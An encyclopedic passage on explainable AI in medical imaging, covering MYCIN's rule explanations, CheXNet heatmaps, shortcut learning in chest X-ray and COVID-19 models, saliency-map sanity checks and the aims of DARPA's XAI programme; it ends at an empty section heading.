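# Explainable AI for image and clinical models: the DARPA programme, prototype networks and the dispute over explanations for clinicians

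## Image classifiers and what an explanation is asked to do

Explainable AI is AI research that tries to give people an understandable account of why a system produced a particular output. In medicine it is older than today's neural networks. MYCIN, a program built at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised physicians on diagnosing and treating infections and could list the rules behind its advice. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) describes how the program stored its knowledge as if-then statements. Under Rule 9, for instance, if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

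When the program asked a question during a consultation, the physician could respond by typing WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example in which the fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. WHY brought up rule 37. The program had already established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen; if the infection had also begun outside the hospital, the rule pointed to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY moved up to the goal and explained why the program was trying to identify the family. HOW moved down to the evidence. When the physician queried the stain result, the program replied "You said so" and cited question 11. The program drew these answers from a stored record of every goal, the rules tried for it and the reason any rule had failed.

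Such a trace was readable because its steps were in a physician's vocabulary. MYCIN's builders composed every rule from 60 primitives, each with an English template, so printing a rule came close to explaining it. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, note that systems of this kind proved too brittle for the real world and that their explanations often fell short of what users needed. The learned models that replaced them build their own representations from data. A programmer can still print every step of such a model, but the steps are multiplications and additions that nobody has given a meaning.

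### From pixels to class scores

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) reduced its chest X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, so the computer received each one as 50,176 brightness values. The model is a convolutional neural network, which processes an image with small filters. A filter is a grid of numbers called weights, often three by three. The network multiplies each weight by the value underneath it, adds the products, writes the sum into a new grid, then shifts the filter along and repeats. One filter may give large sums at edges, another at fine stripes. The next layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's grids, so later filters respond to combinations of earlier responses.

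CheXNet reduces the image to a much smaller grid. It has the 121-layer design that Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*. Its first filters move two pixels at a time, which halves the width to 112. Further steps merge neighbouring values and reduce the width to 56, 28, 14 and finally 7. Each of the 49 remaining cells corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels in the film and holds 1,024 numbers, one for every feature that the network computes at that position. This list of numbers is a latent patch. The grid holds 49 × 1,024 = 50,176 numbers in total, which happens to equal the number of brightness values in the input. Because the filters are stacked, a latent patch can also draw on pixels well outside its own square.

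The last stage is short. In the procedure of *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), the network averages each feature over all the patches, multiplies each average by a weight specific to the class, and adds up the results. For a class such as pneumonia:

score = constant + sum over all features of (class weight × average of the feature over 49 patches)

If a feature averages 0.5 over the film and its pneumonia weight is 2, it adds 1 to the pneumonia score. A final function converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, which people read as a probability.

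Because this stage consists only of sums, one can apply the class weights to each patch first and get 49 patch scores. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, explain that subtracting the constant from the class score and multiplying the result by the number of patches gives the sum of the patch scores. Showing the patch scores as colours over the film produces a heatmap, an overlay marking the regions to which a method attributes the output.

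A person can therefore learn where in the grid the score came from, but the weights do not show what the network responded to there. The weights come from training, in which a program runs labelled films through the network (98,637 of them for CheXNet's pneumonia task) and adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the error. This procedure does not specifically reward features that a radiologist could name. The weights are also the same for every film, so by themselves they cannot explain one output, which depends on how they combine with that patient's pixels. The 201-layer version of the design has about 20 million weights. Huang and colleagues inspected a smaller trained network and found that its layers spread their weights over the outputs of many earlier layers, which leaves no short path for a reader to follow.

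Someone has to choose a threshold to turn a model's probability into a yes or no. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model does not flag. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, so a model cannot do well on a rare disease by answering "healthy" every time. The area under the curve (AUC), which needs no threshold, is the chance that a random film with the disease scores higher than a random film without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. At Stanford, the convolutional network of Chapagai and colleagues ranked films for oedema (fluid in the lungs) with an AUC of 0.83, but with the threshold from its training hospital it detected fewer than 1% of cases.

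### The jobs an explanation may have

MYCIN's trace suited physicians who wanted to check the program's advice. Clancey reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an account of trying to teach medicine from the same rules, that the trace helped students much less. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The program could show that it had used the rule, but it could not explain that the drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, because nobody had entered that reason. The order of the program's questions did not always have a medical reason either, because it tried rules in the order in which people had typed them in.

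Explanations of image classifiers serve at least four purposes. One is to help developers and auditors find faults in a model. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that nobody can list in advance every situation in which a complex system may fail, so an explanation partly substitutes for the tests that nobody thought to write. An auditor looks for patterns across many cases and can spend days on them.

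A clinician has to decide whether to accept a single output while a patient waits. The explanation should support appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. An explanation that only raises confidence in every output leads to over-reliance, where the clinician follows the AI even when it is wrong.

Patients and regulators may want a decision justified in terms they can question. According to Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to come with enough information for the people deploying them to interpret the outputs, but it prescribes no explanation method.

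The remaining use of explanations is to learn something new about a disease. A researcher who suspects that a network has detected a sign unknown to radiologists wants a general pattern. The explanation must describe the model correctly, and the pattern must also hold in patients.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow that some systems need no explanation, either because their errors do little harm or because long use has shown their results to be trustworthy. They give postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. A central question in the dispute over explanations for clinicians is whether a well-tested diagnostic model can also go without one.

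### A chest drain

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, with air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. Rajpurkar and colleagues printed an X-ray of a patient with both a pneumothorax and a tube. CheXNet got the diagnosis right, and in the caption under the heatmap they credit the model with detecting the abnormal lung.

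*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives reason to doubt that reading. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a reproduction of CheXNet and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. Labelling the test films for drains confirmed that the model did worse without them. The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without one, but the overall figure of 0.87 hid this gap because 80% of the cases had drains. The drain was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the condition itself. This shortcut is dangerous because the patients with drains are already being treated, and an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

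The problem persisted after CheXNet. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) traced much of a gap in pneumothorax performance between men and women to drains. The gap was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the data for drains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) reports signs of the same shortcut in MedCLIP, a newer model. The model's later layers gave higher pneumothorax scores to films with a drain but no pneumothorax than to films with neither.

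*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) shows a film of a patient who has a chest tube but no pneumothorax. The model's output is "pneumothorax", and the maps from four explanation methods all point to the tube. The maps are very useful to a developer because they expose the shortcut. They are much less useful to a clinician deciding about a single output, because the answer may be right even when the evidence for it is bad. In the audit by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, the model's pneumothorax calls were right 90% of the time on films with a chest tube and 60% of the time on films without one. If the maps on those films also pointed to the tube, a clinician who rejected every such call would mostly be rejecting correct answers. The maps would also fail to justify the diagnosis to the patient, and a researcher would learn nothing about collapsed lungs from them.

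Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps can help decide when to accept or reject a model's output, using 303,768 decisions per model from hospitals in the United States and Vietnam. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest and whether that separated correct positive calls from false ones. For their convolutional network at its training hospital, the AUC was 0.484, about chance, compared with 0.646 for the model's own confidence. At the Vietnamese site, the maps were somewhat informative (0.618), but less so than confidence. Adding the maps to a confidence-based error detector improved it by no more than 0.011 at any site. No radiologists took part, so the study doesn't show how readers would use the maps.

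### Faithful, plausible, or both

An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computed, and its plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. Wienholt and colleagues separate the two with a thought experiment. Suppose that in a dataset every X-ray with a fracture carries the marker "R" and every X-ray without one carries "L", and that a network has learned to classify the images by the letters alone. One explanation method always highlights the letter, while another highlights bones at random. The second will look better to a radiologist and score better on any test that counts how often the highlight lands on a fracture, even though it describes nothing the network did.

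The CheXNet film shows how hard it can be to tell the difference in practice. The tube and the collapsed lung are in the same part of the chest, and each cell of the 7 × 7 grid covers a seventh of the film's width. A warm patch there could mean that the model responded to the tube or to the collapsed lung.

Researchers have tried to make explanations faithful in two ways. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training by a separate method that plays no part in the model's decision. Most heatmaps are of this kind, and their faithfulness needs checking. A model is interpretable by design if its own computation is meant to serve as the explanation. Examples include prototype networks, which compare parts of a new image with parts of training images, and MedicalPatchNet. MedicalPatchNet cuts an X-ray into 64 squares, scores each separately and averages the scores, so a map of the scores shows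 the calculation itself. On ten chest findings, it matched an ordinary network (mean AUC 0.907 against 0.908).

The boundary is less clear than the names suggest. CheXNet's patch scores also add up exactly to its output, but each latent patch mixes in information from pixels elsewhere, so a high score in one cell may partly come from a marker outside it. MedicalPatchNet prevents this by letting no information pass between squares. But an ordinary opaque network still scores each square, so the explanation shows which squares affected the output but not why.

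### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the ways of testing an explanation by how closely they resemble actual use. In application-grounded evaluation, real users perform a real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the explanation, and the experimenter checks whether they catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose comparing the result with a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other people help.

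Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. Participants might see an input with an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct, or work out what change to the input would alter the output. They might also pick the better of two explanations, which is the easiest test to run and measures plausibility.

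In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher computes a stand-in for an explanation's quality, such as how few features it uses, without involving human participants. This is cheap and repeatable, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or measure being used. They left open the problem of which stand-ins suit which real tasks. They suggested a large table of tasks against methods, with a result from a real application in every cell, but conceded that filling it would be expensive.

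## Heatmap explanations and how they fared on photographs and scans (2013 onwards)

A heatmap method may measure how a tiny change in one pixel affects the output, how much a region contributes to the class score, or how much the output drops when a region is removed. The resulting maps can differ for the same image and network, so readers need to know how a map was made before interpreting it.

### The plain gradient

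Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a model that anyone can read, one whose class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. There, the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any one image it behaves roughly like one, much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. For images I near a particular image I₀:

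score(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂score/∂I at I₀

Each number in w is the gradient for one pixel, the rate at which the class score changes as the pixel's value changes. If raising a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, its gradient is 2. One backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, gives every pixel's gradient at once. The map shows the absolute value of each gradient or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value among each pixel's three colour channels.

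The resulting heatmap shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, not how much each pixel contributes to it. In a weighted sum, a pixel with the value 0 adds nothing to the score, but its gradient equals its weight, which may be large. Taking absolute values also hides whether increasing a pixel's value would raise or lower the score. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the method and describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at", a convenient shorthand that goes beyond what the calculation supports.

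Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps by using them to locate objects. They had trained their network on 1.2 million photographs with labels that did not give the objects' positions. To locate an object, they took the pixels with the highest gradients, extended the region to areas of similar colour and drew a box around it. In the 2013 ImageNet competition, which allowed five guesses per photograph, this method had an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained with boxes. The result was respectable for a network trained without boxes, but the test measured how well a map covered the object, and a map can accurately show which pixels the network relied on without covering the whole object.

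Gradient maps also look grainy. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe several attempts to clean them up:

- Guided Backpropagation alters the backward pass. Networks contain units called ReLUs, which turn negative values into zero on the way forward. This method also turns negative gradients into zero at those units on the way back.
- Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value, so a pixel with the value 0 gets no credit.
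- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and then multiplies by the difference between the two.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.

### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

CheXNet's patch scores, laid over the X-ray, form a class activation map. The method requires a network with the same kind of last stage as CheXNet. Many networks of the time ended differently, so *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* removed the last layers from several well-known ones and retrained them, which lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points in most cases. Its best version, with some hand-tuning of the boxes, located objects with an error of 37.1%, compared with 26.7% for the same design trained on boxes.

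Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to rebuild anything. Their method works on the grids of numbers inside a convolutional network, usually those of the last convolutional layer. Each feature has its own grid, called a channel. The calculation has two steps:

weight of channel k = average over all cells of ∂(class score)/∂(value in the cell)

map = ReLU(sum over all channels of weight × channel)

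The weight of channel Aᵏ is αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, where y is the class score and Z is the number of cells in the channel. The map is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ). The ReLU replaces negative totals with zero, because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the regions that raise the class score. The small map is then stretched to the size of the image.

Take a network with a 2 × 2 grid and two channels, [[4, 0], [1, 0]] and [[0, 3], [0, 2]]. Suppose that the gradients in the first channel are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. Their average is 0.5, so the first channel's weight is 0.5. Let the second channel's weight be −0.2, meaning that more of this feature lowers the score. The calculation then runs:

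0.5 × [[4, 0], [1, 0]] = [[2, 0], [0.5, 0]]

−0.2 × [[0, 3], [0, 2]] = [[0, −0.6], [0, −0.4]]

sum = [[2, −0.6], [0.5, −0.4]]

after the ReLU = [[2, 0], [0.5, 0]]

The finished map is warm at the top left, faintly warm at the bottom left and blank on the right. A viewer cannot tell that the right-hand side counted against the class, because a blank cell may mean either "irrelevant" or "evidence against". Selvaraju and colleagues address this by reversing the sign of the gradients and repeating the calculation. Here that gives [[0, 0.6], [0, 0.4]], a map of the regions that would make the network change its decision.

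Averaging the gradients also discards differences in sensitivity between locations. In the example, the score was four times as sensitive to the first feature at the top left (0.8) as at the bottom right (0.2), but Grad-CAM gives the feature the same weight everywhere. For a network built like CheXNet, the averaging loses nothing because each channel's gradients are equal in all cells. The Grad-CAM map then matches the class activation map, except that its scale differs and it omits negative values. For other networks, the averaging is an approximation.

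To test the approximation, Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with occlusion, a slow but direct method that covers a patch of the image, runs the network again and records the change in the score. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM and occlusion was 0.254, where 1 would mean the same ordering of regions and 0 no relation. Three earlier methods reached between 0.168 and 0.220. These results support the team's conclusion that Grad-CAM was more faithful than its rivals, but a correlation of 0.25 is still low.

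Their most practical result came from a network that sorted photographs into doctors and nurses. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hair. The training photographs, taken from an image search, showed men in 78% of the doctor pictures and women in 93% of the nurse pictures. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so slightly that a person would not notice, and the network became certain that it showed an airliner. The Grad-CAM maps for "dog" and "cat" still highlighted the right animals, and they present this as robustness. But the network had given both animals a probability of practically zero. Grad-CAM can produce a map for any class, whatever the network concluded, so a well-placed map can accompany an entirely wrong output.

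### Hiding parts of the image

Gradient methods need access to the inside of the network. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs only its outputs. The program first cuts the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It makes many copies of the image with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, and runs the model on each copy. Then it looks for a simple weighted sum of "patch present" and "patch absent" that reproduces the model's outputs, by making this total as small as possible:

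sum over all copies of closeness × (model's output − weighted sum)²

Copies that resemble the original image get more weight, so the fit is best near that image. The program also limits the number of superpixels in the sum (ten in the paper's photographic example).

Suppose an image has two superpixels, A and B. The model gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 for the whole image, 0.3 with A hidden, 0.8 with B hidden and 0.2 with both hidden. The sum 0.2 + 0.6 (if A is visible) + 0.1 (if B is visible) reproduces all four outputs, so LIME highlights A. Such an exact fit is rare. If either superpixel alone were enough to keep the output at 0.9, no weighted sum would match all four cases. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly non-linear model may have no faithful explanation of this form, and suggest measuring the quality of the fit and showing it to the user.

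There was good evidence that LIME's explanations were faithful for text. In a test on classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words or other features for any review, so that the right answer was known, LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. On images, its explanations also depend on how the program draws the superpixels. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, tried four ways of drawing them on biological images and found that the highlighted parts varied strongly. LIME's usual algorithm, Quick-Shift, agreed least with the areas that a person had marked. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which grew out of work on medical images, reports a similar problem, that noise can distort the superpixels and therefore the regions LIME marks as relevant. Its remedy is to let people draw the regions by hand, which makes the map more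 readable but also lets their expectations influence it.

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran the best-known experiment on whether such maps reveal a shortcut. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Then 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten classified photographs, two of them misclassified because the classifier relied on snow, followed by the same ten with LIME's explanations. Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

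The change is large, but no comparison group simply looked at the photographs a second time. The task also suited the method, because snow occupies its own part of the picture, everyone can recognise it, and nearly half the students had thought of it without help.

### Randomising the network

Guided Backpropagation makes attractive maps with crisp outlines of the object. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether such maps depend on the network at all. A method meant to help someone debug a model should produce maps that change when the model does.

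In its first test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, with random numbers to destroy what it had learned. It did this in 17 stages, from the output to the input, and redrew the maps after each stage. It repeated the test with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and also tried randomising one layer at a time.

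In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images instead of altering a trained network's weights. They then trained a network until it matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of those images. It could do this only by memorising the labels, and on new images it did no better than guessing. The researchers compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They argue that an explanation that is the same for both networks cannot be about the relation between images and labels. They give the example of a map that stays the same when diagnoses are assigned to CT scans at random.

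Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. In the weight test, their maps did not change however much of the network was randomised. In the shuffled-label test, the Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit, so a casual viewer would accept them.

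Integrated Gradients and gradient × input fell in between. After several stages of randomisation, their maps of a bird still looked like the bird, but the signs were scrambled, so support and opposition no longer matched the original. The maps were similar if the signs were ignored, but the rank correlation dropped to about zero almost at once when the signs were kept. The bird stayed visible because both methods multiply gradients by the image, whose shapes show through even when the gradients are noise.

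For comparison, Adebayo and colleagues ran an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. Its pictures looked strikingly like those of the methods that failed. The team worked out why for a network with a single layer of 3 × 3 filters, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring units are switched on. That pattern is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map whatever the filter has learned. To a human viewer, the outline of a bird then looks like a good reason for the network to answer "bird".

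The results depended partly on the measure used. On the structural similarity index (SSIM), which scores how alike two pictures are, Inception v3's Grad-CAM maps stayed as similar to the originals as the maps from the two failing methods. Adebayo and colleagues still counted Grad-CAM as sensitive. They described their tests as a step towards better evaluation, not a judgement on existing methods.

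### Objections to the test

Others still often read it as a verdict, and objections followed. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that maps for trained and random networks can look alike because of the task, in particular the choice of images. A picture from the digit collection contains only a digit. Even an untrained network responds more to pen strokes than to empty background, so the correct maps for a trained network and a random one may both show the digit.

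Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct map had to differ between networks. In one, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for an untrained one. On digits with an added rectangle or circle, it highlighted the shape for a network trained to name shapes and the digit for one trained to name digits. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation must depend on the model, but they argue that this requirement, properly tested, is so weak that it barely separates the methods.

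Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a stranger problem, which is that noise does well. One factor in the SSIM formula is

(2 × covariance + C) / (variance of map 1 + variance of map 2 + C)

where C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the fraction is close to zero and the test records a large change. A method that draws random dots would get an excellent score. Plain gradients are themselves noisy, so some of their success may come from the noise and not from any sensitivity to what the network learned.

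Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the procedure. If those layers do not respond to a pixel, no later layer can, and a faithful map should leave that pixel blank before and after the upper layers are randomised. In their experiment with the VGG-16 network, a lake's surface and some grass stayed irrelevant after they had randomised everything above the twelfth layer. This argument no longer applies once every layer is random. Guided Backpropagation's maps still showed no change at that stage, and only an explanation like Yona and Greenfeld's can justify that result.

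For their third piece of evidence, they covered parts of photographs with a blurred copy, in the order given by each map, and tracked the network's output. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, which reverses the ranking from the randomisation test. They note that this test also has a weakness, because a partly blurred photograph is unlike anything in the training data.

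The objections weaken the case against Guided Backpropagation more than they support any particular map. Randomisation can identify a method that would draw the same picture for any network on a given task, but passing the test doesn't show that a method is reliable, because noise also passes. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that no current test can evaluate a heatmap method independently of the task. Researchers still cite a pass as evidence for a method. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of a new image classifier change when its weights are randomised, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". Given the work by Binder and colleagues, that inference needs further support.

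### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

In medicine, doubts about heatmaps became hard to separate from doubts about the models. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, reproduced CheXNet and tested it on 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. When they trained it on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai together, it reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sites, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

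The first figure was inflated because 34.2% of films at Mount Sinai had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the NIH. A program that used only the name of the hospital would have scored 0.861. Within each hospital, where the name doesn't help, the same model scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

To test whether the difference in disease rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the AUC was 0.739 on films from the training hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 for the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 for Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 films there showed pneumonia, but the rise at the training hospitals is hard to explain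 unless the model learned to tell the two hospitals apart.

A network trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of the NIH films and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Zech and colleagues drew class activation maps for this network, and some highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the film to mark left or right. The token looks different in different hospitals, so the network could use it as a shortcut to identify where a film came from.

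However, the map is vivid partly because of how it was processed. In a sample of 100 NIH films, an average of 36 of the 49 grid cells were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The raw maps were therefore warm almost everywhere, and the token stood out only after the researchers had subtracted the average. The network did not need the token, so cropping it out would not solve the problem, although the finished map might suggest that it would. Zech and colleagues suspect that the network picked up subtle differences in image processing or compression, which are spread over the whole film.

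The researchers found another shortcut at Mount Sinai without using a heatmap. A network could tell portable films taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. When the researchers later looked through the images themselves, they discovered that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the hospital stored the emergency films with black and white reversed. They describe heatmaps and similar tools as "inexact".

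### COVID-19 films from different sources

Researchers built many X-ray models within months during the COVID-19 pandemic, often with training data that made shortcuts possible. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this kind. The 408 positive films came from a public collection gathered largely from figures in scientific articles, and the 112,120 negative films came from the NIH. Any difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

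The models did well on held-out films from the same sources but lost half of their performance on films from Spain's Valencia region. Training on the Spanish films and testing on the first collection caused a similar drop. DeGrave and colleagues looked for less troubling explanations, but simpler models did no better, and it did not help to count as positive only the Spanish patients whose films a radiologist had judged to show signs of COVID-19.

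The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the left-right markers. They also highlighted arrows that authors had drawn on published figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. To test whether these features affected the predictions, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative film. The marker from the positive film raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 and the other lowered them. Both effects were larger than those of swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the film, where patient positioning differed between the sources, also raised the predicted odds.

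This is the strongest medical case for heatmaps, and DeGrave and colleagues conclude from it that explainable AI should be a precondition for clinical use. They also argue that testing alone is not enough, because some shortcuts work in every hospital. A network can identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam from films in both collections. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both places, a model can pass an external test without detecting any disease.

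The case, however, supports using a heatmap to identify a feature the model may be wrongly relying on, then confirming it with an experiment on the image. Without the experiment, a map can just as easily reassure people about a flawed model. *Human-level COVID-19 diagnosis from low-dose CT scans* prints Grad-CAM maps of three slices, one from a patient with another pneumonia and two from patients with COVID-19, with captions stating that the model is "paying attention to relevant locations of the image". Three well-placed maps are compatible with a sound model, but also with one that relies on some other property of the same tissue or behaves differently on the slices not shown.

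### Where, but not what

A heatmap has one value for each place in an image, so it can show only where the network responded. If the lower left lung is highlighted, the network may have responded to the cloudiness of an infection, the sharpness of the image there, or the way a scanner renders ribs. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels every brown-tinted photograph "retro", no selection of superpixels can explain the label, because the tint is equally present in all of them.

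Medical data can also contain shortcuts like the brown tint. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that were each trained to detect one property, such as sharpness or contrast, and then tested on four collections of chest X-rays. If a network could separate the COVID-19 films from the rest better than chance, the collection contained that shortcut. COVIDx, an early collection compiled by computer scientists, contained both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts, while three collections curated by medical professionals contained neither. A model that exploited the sharpness of COVIDx films could still produce heatmaps centred on the lungs, which would give a radiologist no reason to object.

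One defence of heatmaps is that they can be used alongside other methods. DeGrave and colleagues trained a different kind of network to redraw films negative for COVID-19 so that they resembled positive ones, and vice versa. The redrawn films showed what had changed as well as where. The lungs became cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but markers and annotations also appeared or vanished, and the image borders changed in brightness. The COVID-19 models usually assigned a redrawn film to its new class, so the changes included most of what the models relied on. This method requires training another large network, and a person must still compare the pairs and recognise which differences are medical.

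That last step also limits the search for shortcuts that nobody suspects. The snow, the doctors' hair and the left-right markers were visible objects in definite places, and each meant something to the person looking at the map. The reversed greyscale at Mount Sinai was also visible, but it covered the whole film rather than one place. Viewers must also know what does not belong in a highlighted region, and many would accept a highlighted heart or diaphragm as part of a reasonable diagnosis.

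More recent work, including the 2026 test by Chapagai and colleagues, has not removed these limits. Barbosa and colleagues reviewed the literature up to July 2026. They say explanation methods help detect bias and spurious correlations, but list limited fidelity and misleading interpretations among the methods' main weaknesses.

Some developers now look for possible shortcuts in the images before they train a model. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found so few clinically viable models, and warns that adding more data does not necessarily help. Its program, AutoQC, sorts and standardises large collections of films, reports statistics on them and selects a subset for manual review, so that a person can find an odd marker or an inverted film before a network learns from it.

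## What DARPA's explainable AI programme set out to do (2015–2018)

Researchers mostly judged heatmaps by comparing them with the network or with the image. In 2015 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, began planning a programme to judge explanations by how well they help the people who receive them. In its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA sought machine learning techniques and ways of presenting explanations that together would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

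Gunning and Aha give the agency's definition of an explainable AI system as one that can give a human user the reasons for its outputs, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and help the user anticipate its future behaviour. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a set of slides for prospective bidders, lists six questions from the user: why the system did something, why it did not choose an alternative, when it succeeds, when it fails, when it deserves trust, and how to correct an error.

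A heatmap can help answer "Why did you do that?" and, if it marks evidence against the output, why the system did not choose an alternative. The questions about success, failure and trust concern the model's behaviour over many cases, so explaining a single output can't settle them. Correcting errors was the most ambitious item. DARPA conceded in the call that this was probably beyond most machine learning techniques of the time, and Gunning's slides listed it as "extra credit".

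### Why the target was an analyst or an operator

DARPA had two kinds of user in mind. An intelligence analyst receives recommendations from an algorithm that searches large collections of images, video and text. Many of these recommendations are false alarms, and the analyst must decide which to pursue and which to report as evidence. A test operator tries out an autonomous system, such as a drone, and must decide when to use it on later missions, often under conditions its designers did not plan for.

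Neither of them built the model. A developer has the training data, can run the model on thousands of cases and can retrain it, whereas the analyst has one recommendation and a decision to make. This affected which explanations were useful. For drones, DARPA wanted explanations of high-level decisions that matter to a mission, not of low-level motor control. According to Gunning and Aha, the agency preferred the word "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted the teams to draw on the psychology of explanation.

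A clinician with an AI's reading of an X-ray is in much the same position as the analyst. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), an update on the programme, listed medicine among the fields that needed explainable AI, but neither of the programme's two test areas was medical.

### Three technical strategies

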